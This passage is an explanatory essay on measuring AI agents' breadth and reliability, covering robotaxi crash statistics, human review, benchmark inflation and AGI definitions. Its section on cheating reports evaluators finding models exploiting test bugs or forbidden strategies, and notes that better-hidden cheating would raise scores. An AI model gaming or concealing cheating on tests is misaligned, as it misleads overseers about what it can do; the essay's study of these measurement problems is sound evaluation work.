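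Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so they reflect current driving rather than the best human driving. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, made a harder comparison, with human drivers in recent car models. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

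Waymo publishes these results and developed much of the method, which is a reason for caution. But federal rules require it to report crashes, peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The reductions are also large enough that a modest bias in the comparison is unlikely to explain them.

The results don't extend to roads outside the operational domain. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) notes that its cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. A low crash rate also doesn't imply a high rate of completed trips, because a car that stops and waits for help hasn't crashed, though its passenger may arrive late. Although nobody sits behind the wheel, Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations.

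At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of an injury crash. Few tests of office agents could detect a failure that rare. Many of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. It had 88 of these against an expected 169, a 48% reduction, compared with a 96% reduction at intersections. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, including those where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

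These crash counts shouldn't be compared directly with those for driver assistance. A widely sold assistance system covers many more miles, so it will have more crashes even if it is equally safe per mile. Rates per mile aren't directly comparable either, because drivers may use assistance mostly on freeways, where conditions differ from city streets. Reporting rules also skew comparisons with human drivers, because robotaxi operators must report contact that causes even slight property damage, while most human crash records include only collisions reported to the police.

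A larger problem is that the crash rate of a car with a human supervisor measures the driver and the software together. Suppose an assistance system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once per million miles. A driverless car with the same crash rate makes an uncorrected mistake only once per million miles, so it is 100 times as reliable as the assistance software. Judging the assistance software also requires knowing how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

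Broad systems can still prevent a lot of harm. Waymo cites evidence that automatic emergency braking halves the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead, and that these make up about a quarter of all crashes. Emergency braking therefore prevents roughly one crash in eight, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's. But carmakers can install it in ordinary cars that people drive everywhere, so it could prevent more crashes in total than a robotaxi service confined to a few cities.

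### One factory job and ten simulated ones

The contrast is similar in robotics, though the evidence is thinner. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The same month, Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which the best general-purpose language model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten simulated tasks.

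The two tests differ in their robots, models, tasks and surroundings, so the gap of 35 points doesn't measure how much reliability falls as breadth increases. The factory result comes from real equipment but covers only one job, while the simulation has more variety but leaves out much that can go wrong with a physical robot. A 96% success rate also isn't necessarily enough for unsupervised work. If the rate applies to each part, a line that handles 1,000 parts a day would have about 40 failures, and whether that is acceptable depends on how easily a worker can fix them.

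General-purpose models are improving quickly at simulated robotics. Anthropic ran another test, RoboDojo Sim, and reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Such gains make the general approach more promising, but a factory manager would still need repeated trials of the particular job.

### How companies make agents reliable enough to use

Companies can use a model before it is reliable on its own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use, and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed them. It found that practitioners make agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than through new algorithms. For a refund agent, such a design might limit how much it can pay, fix the order of its steps, and require a person to approve unusual cases. These restrictions make the agent less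 general but keep its mistakes small or easy to catch.

In a 2026 study of more than 80,000 AI users, Anthropic found that unreliability was the concern they mentioned most. This suggests that AI can be widely used even when many people distrust it, perhaps because they can check much of what they ask for. The finding doesn't show how often AI fails, since people may remember one serious mistake better than many routine successes.

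### The benefit and cost of human review

Review lets people use an agent that fails often, provided that checking its work is much quicker than doing it. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who asks for a result, checks it, tries again if it is poor, and eventually does the task without help. In the simplest version, with one attempt, the expected time is

R + (1 − p)T,

where R is the time to review a result, p is the agent's success rate, and T is the time the expert needs to do the task. Using the agent saves time when p is greater than R/T. With a seven-hour task and a one-hour review, this requires a success rate of only about 14%. At GDPval's top score of 47.6%, the expected time is 4.7 hours, a saving of about a third.

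More attempts can help a great deal, or make matters worse, depending on how the failures are distributed. The following figures assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that failed work has no value:

| Agent | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 47.6% of the time on every task | 4.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Always succeeds on 47.6% of tasks and never on the others | 4.7 hours | 5.7 hours |

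The erratic agent is more useful here because another attempt often fixes a failure. Retrying a task that the consistent agent has failed wastes an hour. If the expert learned which tasks the consistent agent always fails and stopped assigning them, the average would fall to 4.1 hours, still longer than with the erratic agent. Agents with a high pass@k are therefore more useful when review is reliable.

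Real reviewers miss some failures. If a reviewer misses 10% of them but accepts all good work, about a tenth of the results accepted from either agent will be faulty. A more thorough review would catch more failures but take longer. GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. Those evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare against, which an ordinary client wouldn't have.

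Automated review is cheaper, but it isn't yet good enough to replace human evaluators of varied creative work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older AI models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work it approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. Evaluators had to open the 3D model in design software to find the problem, and AI judges still have difficulty with this kind of work.

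The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, and critic agents improved the work other agents delivered. AI review can therefore reduce the number of failures a person sees, even when it shouldn't make the final decision.

Review also limits how much a company can gain from a better agent. When the success rate rises from 47.6% to 95%, the expected time for the seven-hour task falls from 4.7 hours to 1.35, of which review takes one hour. Removing the review saves that hour but leaves every failure undetected. At 95% success, review is still worthwhile if an undetected failure costs more than about 27 hours of the expert's work. At 99%, the threshold is 107 hours. A company can therefore stop checking rough summaries at a lower success rate than it would need to stop checking loan contracts.

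### Which systems and results become public

Evidence from deployed systems overstates how well AI works in general, because companies tend to keep the systems that succeed and abandon the others. *Measuring Agents in Production* interviewed teams that had agents in use, so it is a good guide to what successful teams do, but it doesn't show how many teams used the same methods and failed. Evidence from robotaxis has a similar bias, since Waymo decides where its cars are ready to operate without a driver. Estimating the chance that a new project will succeed would also require a count of failed pilots.

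Companies can also choose which results to publish. A developer may announce a benchmark where its model leads and omit one where it trails, and a customer may be more willing to describe a successful project than a cancelled one. This is less of a problem for robotaxis, because operators must report their crashes and Waymo publishes the miles driven. Most office agents have no comparable public record of failures and attempts, so outsiders usually can't calculate a failure rate.

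## How each measure can be inflated

People can make an agent look better than it is by leaving out bad results or by changing what counts as a task, a success or a run. Some of these changes are deliberate, but many inflated scores come from honest mistakes by benchmark designers.

Honest mistakes in a benchmark can also lower a score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. In OSWorld, which tests agents on computer tasks, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. This made a leading open agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low.

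Outsiders can rarely prove intent. The best evidence of deliberate inflation is a choice that someone made after seeing the results and didn't disclose.

### Counting attempts and setting a low bar

The simplest way to inflate breadth is to count attempts as successes. For example, Anthropic presents its figure of 49% of jobs as a measure of use, so quoting it as the share of jobs Claude can do would overstate Claude's breadth.

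A low bar for success also inflates breadth, as the office agent's range of breadth scores showed. Testers can honestly use a low bar if they state it, so they should report the required success rate and standard of quality with every breadth score.

### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues asked two questions about each benchmark: whether an agent could pass a task without the ability it was meant to test, and whether the grader's verdict matched what the agent had achieved. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws of the first kind and seven had flaws of the second. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. These are some of the effects on scores:

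| Benchmark | Subject | Effect of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-bench, airline | Customer service | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| Tau-bench, retail | Customer service | An agent that does nothing scores 6% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics chips | Scores for correctness are about 31 points too high |
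| WebArena | Using websites | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

In tau-bench, some customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database hasn't changed. But an agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all these tasks without reading the policy. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, which must therefore have failed some of these tasks.

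Repeated runs don't expose this flaw. The do-nothing agent succeeds every time on 38% of the tasks and never on the rest, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 38% for any number of runs. Its breadth is therefore 38% at every level of reliability. An ordinary agent's pass^k falls as the number of runs grows, so the do-nothing agent looks better by comparison as the reliability test gets stricter.

A benchmark designer can show this inflation by publishing the score of an agent that does nothing and by reporting results on forbidden requests separately. The airline set has 50 tasks, of which 19 are forbidden requests. An agent that passes 15 of those and 16 of the other 31 scores 62% overall but only 52% on the tasks that require action.

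Even small grading errors can change a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, in which agents passed 5.2% of tasks with incorrect patches. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### Counting one skill many times

Suppose a benchmark has one task for each of ten skills, and an agent has mastered four of them. Its breadth is 40%. If the designer replaces one of the tasks the agent can do with eleven slight variations of it, the agent passes 14 of 20 tasks and its breadth rises to 70% without gaining any new skill.

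A breadth score can be inflated unintentionally, because some kinds of task are much easier to write than others and can end up overrepresented. To prevent this, a designer can group similar tasks into families, as METR does for its confidence intervals, and give each family the same total weight, however many tasks it contains. People can still disagree about where one skill ends and another begins.

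### Publishing the best of several results

Reporting the best of several runs turns a measure of one attempt into pass@k. With three runs, this raises agent A's score from 60% to 94%. A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and choose which score to publish. On this leaderboard, later renamed LMArena, people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The study used data on about two million comparisons and 243 models. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. No academic laboratory had any private versions during the period studied.

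To measure the benefit of publishing only the higher of two ratings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The gap was within the margin of error, roughly 20 points either way for each copy. A developer who published only the higher one would have gained four places by luck.

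More copies would give a larger advantage. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest of 27 ratings for identical models would average about 20 points above their true rating. Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of the differences in their ratings would have been real. Choosing the best of several candidates is normal in development, but the published score becomes misleading when luck in the selection has raised it, or when the company releases a different version from the one it tested.

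Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their main proposal is to publish every submitted model's score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. This would also work for agent benchmarks, as long as developers can't run the same test privately before they submit.

### Training on tasks like the test

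Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely follows the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, though the experiment doesn't show whether either company trained on it.

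METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of leading models in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks, with publicly known topics. It adds that one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. A developer might get these without trying to influence the chart, because it already wants to sell models that are good at machine learning and cybersecurity.

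An agent may really be able to do a benchmark's tasks even though they no longer represent the wider range of work they were chosen to sample. Hidden tasks of the same kinds wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would do well on those too. The tester would need tasks of kinds that were kept hidden, which few benchmarks have.

### When an agent cheats on the test

An agent can also exploit a fault in the test, even if nobody at the company that developed it wanted that. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The 50% time horizon depends on how METR treats those runs:

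| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. By comparison, honest analysts can differ on whether to include failed human attempts, but including them raised horizons by less than half in ErnestScribbler's analysis. The treatment of cheating also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

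Counting cheating as failure suits an employer, who can't use work that only appears to be finished. But it may underestimate what the model could do if it had to solve the task without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, which fits the lowest estimate better than the highest. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

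The problem affects more than one model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study, published in May, which found that agents inside leading AI companies had cheated in some apparently successful runs of long tasks. According to Metavert, at least 16% of the runs that METR had scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. At that rate, an agent that appeared to succeed on half of its runs at that length would have a legitimate success rate of at most 42%. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few false successes can greatly inflate the longest horizons.

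The wording of a task and the instructions in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. Testers can reduce cheating by stating the rules clearly and fixing known bugs, but people still need to inspect the runs. Two companies using different scaffolds could honestly report different amounts of cheating for the same model.

### Choosing the domain after seeing the results

The easiest way to inflate reliability is to remove the tasks on which an agent failed. Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 60% on each of 100 tasks, and a tester runs each task five times. By chance, A will succeed at least four times on about 34 of them. If the developer then declares those 34 tasks to be A's domain, the recorded success rate is about 85%, but A will still succeed only 60% of the time when those tasks are run again.

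Restricting an agent to the tasks it does well is reasonable when its better results on those tasks aren't due to chance. To check this, the tester can choose the domain using one set of runs and measure reliability with new runs. Testing on new tasks from the same domain is better still, because it also shows whether the developer has described the domain correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton narrowed their test honestly when they left out tau-bench's faulty airline tasks. Other researchers had identified the errors, and the Princeton group published a comparison of the full and reduced sets, so readers can see which scores benefited from the change. Accuracy rose for all the agents, and predictability and safety rose for almost all, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

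A system that declines difficult cases narrows its domain one task at a time. Users may want this, but a developer who publishes the accuracy on attempted tasks without the attempt rate hides how much the domain has narrowed. When a person takes over the declined cases, the company should also count that work.

### An agent that always fails

The Princeton formulas make another kind of inflation possible. For an agent that always fails, the success rate p is zero on every task, so its outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)², is

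(2 × 0 − 1)² = 1.

An agent that always succeeds gets the same score. If the failing agent states the same confidence, c, every time, its Brier score for predictability is 1 − c². That is 0.9975 at 5% confidence and 0.96 at 20%, both above the 0.84 that GPT-5.5 scored on tau-bench.

A hypothetical agent could score a perfect 1.00 for overall reliability with an accuracy of only 4%. The best real agent in the study scored 0.87. The hypothetical agent always completes one easy task out of 26 by the same steps, whatever the wording or format, and abandons the other 25 in the same way each time. If it also states 100% confidence on the easy task and 0% on the rest, its consistency, robustness and predictability are all 1. It needs the one success because robustness is a ratio of two accuracies, which would be zero divided by zero if it failed every task.

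This happens because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from the success rate. They say that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. An agent that knows it can do only one task is easy to manage. Rabanser and colleagues want developers to report reliability alongside accuracy, and a buyer who saw the 4% beside the perfect score would understand at once why that score is worth so little. They also warn that "metrics can be gamed" and that raising the scores without fixing the underlying failures "could create a false sense of security."

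A developer could raise outcome consistency by making an agent decline tasks it sometimes fails. Suppose an agent always succeeds on ten tasks and succeeds half the time on ten others. Its mean success is 75% and its outcome consistency is 0.5. If it stops attempting the uncertain tasks, outcome consistency rises to 1 but mean success falls to 50%. Users benefit only if a failure harms them more than a success helps them. This change doesn't raise pass^k or G(r), because both count a declined task as one the agent cannot do.

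### Mild tests and unreported help

A robustness score depends on how severe the test's disturbances are. The Princeton study's fault test was mild, which is a limitation but not deceptive, because Rabanser and colleagues disclosed its settings. A company could advertise a near-perfect score by choosing a mild test and omitting the settings.

Testers can avoid inflating reliability scores with mild test conditions by stating how severe the conditions are and increasing the severity until the agents start to fail. Aviation authorities require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. For an office agent, a tester could raise the share of failed tool calls from 2% to 10% and then 30%, and plot the success rate at each level. An agent whose success rate falls gradually is safer to deploy than one whose rate collapses at 10%, even if both have perfect scores at 2%.

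Human help can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and an employee silently corrects three quarters of its failures, customers see a success rate of 95%. That figure is accurate for the service but overstates the agent's own reliability, which matters to a company that plans to remove the employee. There seems to be no well-documented case of hidden help raising an agent's benchmark score, but such help would be hard to detect from outside. A buyer should therefore ask for a log of every human intervention and calculate the success rate with and without those interventions.

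### Which defences stop which tricks

Each common defence stops some kinds of inflation and leaves others untouched:

| Defence | What it stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the tasks and domain in advance | Adding easy tasks or dropping hard ones after seeing results | A biased choice at the start; training for the known tasks |
| Hidden tasks | Memorising the answers; training on the exact tasks | Training on similar tasks; faulty grading |
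| Counting declined tasks | Raising accuracy by declining hard cases | False credit from a grader that treats inaction as success |
| Reporting all runs | Publishing only the best run or version | Private tests that nobody records; cheating |
| Breadth at several reliability levels | A low bar for success; presenting occasional success as mastery | Splitting one skill into many tasks; consistent grading errors |

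A task set fixed in advance should still be open to correction. METR (2026) gave its enlarged task set a new version number in January and re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals. If a developer quietly replaced ten tasks and kept the same benchmark name, readers couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from progress or from the new tasks.

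Singh and colleagues point out that a company hosting its own model receives every prompt a tester sends, so it could learn the hidden tasks the first time the model is tested. Rabanser and colleagues suggest benchmarks that generate new tasks and vary details such as the names of data fields. This makes memorised answers less useful, though a developer can still train on tasks from the generator if it is public.

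Reporting all runs is probably the most useful measure for the effort, because a careful tester already has the data. If the published table marks declined runs separately, anyone can calculate the attempt rate, mean success, pass^k and breadth at any reliability level. Buyers can also apply different weights from the developer's. The table can't include runs that the developer made in private, so a leaderboard needs to set rules about which tests count before testing begins.

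None of the five defences corrects a faulty grader. Even if the tasks were fixed in advance, the do-nothing agent on tau-bench would still score 38% in every run and at every reliability level. Finding such errors requires a separate audit, in which people test deliberately useless agents and read the records of successful runs. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

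Audits can miss cheating. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol counts every detected case of cheating as a failure, but any case that reviewers missed still counts as a success. The model's legitimate time horizon could therefore be shorter than the 11.3 hours METR calculated. A model that hid its cheating better would score higher under the same rules.

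## What each measure says about the distance to general AI

An agent's scores for breadth and reliability don't show how far it is from general AI until someone decides how broad and reliable a general AI has to be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that forecasters disagree about evidence, but concludes that much of their apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions of it.

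Some definitions use neither measure. "Transformative AI", for example, means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

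### How definitions combine breadth and performance

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies a system by how well it performs and by whether its scope is narrow or general. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the framework covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and evaluating one's own thinking, and compares the system with people who are skilled at them. Competent AGI would outperform half of those people, expert AGI 90% of them and superintelligent AI all of them. The framework's 2025 update still placed current systems at "emerging AGI", below competent. Todd notes that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random, which is a good reason to compare AI with skilled people.

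If systems are classed only as narrow or general, a Go program and a self-driving car are both narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this split, and their scale from 0 to 5, described earlier, puts the car one grade above the Go program.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties, such as reasoning and attention. A system might fall below the median person on some faculties, beat the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Even that last result would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

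Most people would score below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. The true share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It would be one in eleven if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties.

| Definition | Breadth | Standard of performance |
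|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Skilled people, by percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Ten cognitive faculties | A sample of people, by percentile |

A percentile doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. As with time horizons, an average score doesn't show whether a system always gets the same half of a test right or has a 50% chance on every question.

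### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They equate versatility with breadth and proficiency with depth. They score AI on ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests vary together.

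| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. The project page lists no newer models, so it has no comparable score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

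GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by this measure, 30 points ahead of GPT-4. But three domains (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) did not improve between the two models, and they account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacked. Extending the trend in the total score therefore assumes progress in abilities that had shown none. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

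The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, but they accept that other choices could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 60% without the hearing and speed domains, and 52% if memory storage counted twice.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with resisting one of the tricks described earlier. Psychologists settled the ten domains in advance, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones where its model does badly. The systems tested in 2025 don't meet this definition of AGI, which requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also notes that the score is limited to coverage of domains and doesn't measure whether an ability transfers to unfamiliar conditions.

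Reliability counts for little in the score. Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 of the 100 points, and neither model earned any. A system that did everything else perfectly but constantly made up facts would score 96. Otherwise, the framework tests whether a system can solve each kind of task, and the grader decides what success rate to require.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of its earlier work. They think this takes a lot of computation and doubt that it will work for tasks that build up weeks of context. An agent that relies on rereading will probably do worse as the record grows, which would matter even to an employer who cares only whether the agent remembers last month's instructions, not how. A test based on short tasks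 wouldn't show this decline.

### Averages that penalise weak abilities

An ordinary average lets a high score in mathematics offset a complete lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total instead. The argument is that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Fourati's formula for n domain scores s₁ to sₙ is

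AGI_p = ((1/n) · Σ max(sᵢ, ε)^p)^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. The final score is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. With the earlier domain scores, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

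The constant ε is a floor that replaces any score of zero. Without it, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores were. Fourati sets ε to 0.000001. The paper describes scores as running from 0 to 100, but its results fit a scale from 0 to 1, on which this floor is one ten-thousandth of 1%. Raising the floor to 0.01, or 1% of human level, changes GPT-5's results considerably:

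| Type of average | Floor of 0.000001 | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 58% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 16% | 39% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 21% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 9% |
| Final score | 24% | 36% |

Both floors treat GPT-5's memory storage as practically useless, but the final score is 50% higher with the larger one. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. This test awards whole points, each worth a tenth of a domain, so it can't distinguish a memory at 1% of human level from one at 0.0001%. The data therefore give no reason to prefer the smaller floor.

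The same constant affects Fourati's claim that even 24% is too generous. Fourati applies a geometric mean within each domain, which lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19% because the model scored zero on one of five skills. With a floor of 0.01, the score falls only to 48%.

Fourati also defends the 24% by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. The comparison is weak support because the 24% and the puzzle scores measure different things, and a different floor would have moved the 24% well away from the puzzle scores.

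Despite these problems, the objection to plain averages still holds. GPT-5's zero in memory storage is a serious weakness, and GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 with either floor. In Fourati's simulation of a future model, raising memory storage from 0 to 30% and changing nothing else lifts the ordinary average only from 58% to 61%, but lifts the strict score from 24% to about 55%. The size of that jump also depends on the floor, but improving the weakest ability always raises a strict average more than an ordinary one.

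### An index of jaggedness

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed measuring unevenness separately from the level of ability. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing a model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across tasks, with z capped at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate.

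Their example uses the AIME, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two values of z. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks but improved more on the puzzles, so its index is lower. Morris and colleagues offer the example to illustrate the method and don't endorse these two benchmarks as a measure of either model.

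A model that is two standard deviations below people on every task has an index of 0, as does a model that is two above on every task. This is deliberate, since the index measures only how much a model's pattern of strengths differs from that of people. It resembles the difficulty-based measure described earlier, in which a weak agent can be perfectly general, but it compares models with people. A low index alone is therefore no sign of progress towards AGI. In Morris and colleagues' account, progress depends on the floor of a system's general capability, and jaggedness describes how far its abilities rise above that floor.

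The cap can hide unevenness in very strong models. A model that is 10 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 3 above them in visual puzzles has an index of 0, because both values count as 3. Without the cap, its index would be 3.5.

The index also depends on which people the models are compared with. In the example, the mathematics scores compare them with entrants to a difficult competition, while the puzzle scores compare them with a more ordinary group. If the general public had taken the AIME, both models would probably have reached the cap of 3 in mathematics, raising the index to about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both would look much more jagged, though Gemini 3 Pro would still be the smoother of the two.

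Morris and colleagues think an AI system that is very strong in some sectors could transform society long before its weakest abilities reach human level. They also expect systems with very uneven abilities to complement workers, who would cover the gaps, and systems with more even abilities to replace workers suddenly once the systems become cheap enough. They call for research to test these hypotheses.

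### How reliable people are

General AI can't reasonably require a success rate that people don't reach themselves. METR's data allow a direct comparison, because METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded as well as how long they took. The fitted curves give these approximate success rates for people and GPT-5:

| Length of task | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
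| 1 hour | 56% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

By these curves, the human testers have a 50% time horizon of 98 minutes, while GPT-5's is 137 minutes. If an AI system had to succeed half the time on month-long tasks to count as human-level, it would have to do far better than these testers did on day-long tasks.

One alternative is to define a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to the human success rate. For GPT-5, this horizon is about 4.5 hours. An analysis of METR's data found that the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 7 months over the same period. On this evidence, METR's usual chart understates how quickly models are catching up with people.

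The results are extremely sensitive to the human data, however. The human-relative horizon is the point where the human curve crosses the model's, and when the two are almost parallel, a tiny change in either moves that point a long way. The human curve and the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same slope, so the formula gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released about the same time.

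METR has said that its testers lacked strong incentives to finish the hardest tasks. If better motivated people had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from a geological timescale to 36 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would overtake it with 39 minutes. METR's doubts about its testers' incentives make that higher success rate plausible. The 1.9-month doubling time relies on the same human data, so it is weak evidence about when AI will match people.

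A better human baseline would need people who know the field, have a reason to finish, and can check their work as they would in a job. Testers could then replace the single reliability threshold in G(r) with the human success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would pass a task that people complete 50% of the time, but a 95% success rate would be too low for a task that people complete 99% of the time.

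Even an accurate average of human reliability wouldn't be enough to determine how reliable an agent must be in use. Employers rarely rely on one person's first attempt at important work. Colleagues review it, and an employee who is unsure can ask for help. An agent may therefore match one person's error rate and still be less dependable than the team it would replace. Copies of the same model are also likely to miss the same errors, so one copy checking another may catch fewer errors than one person checking another.

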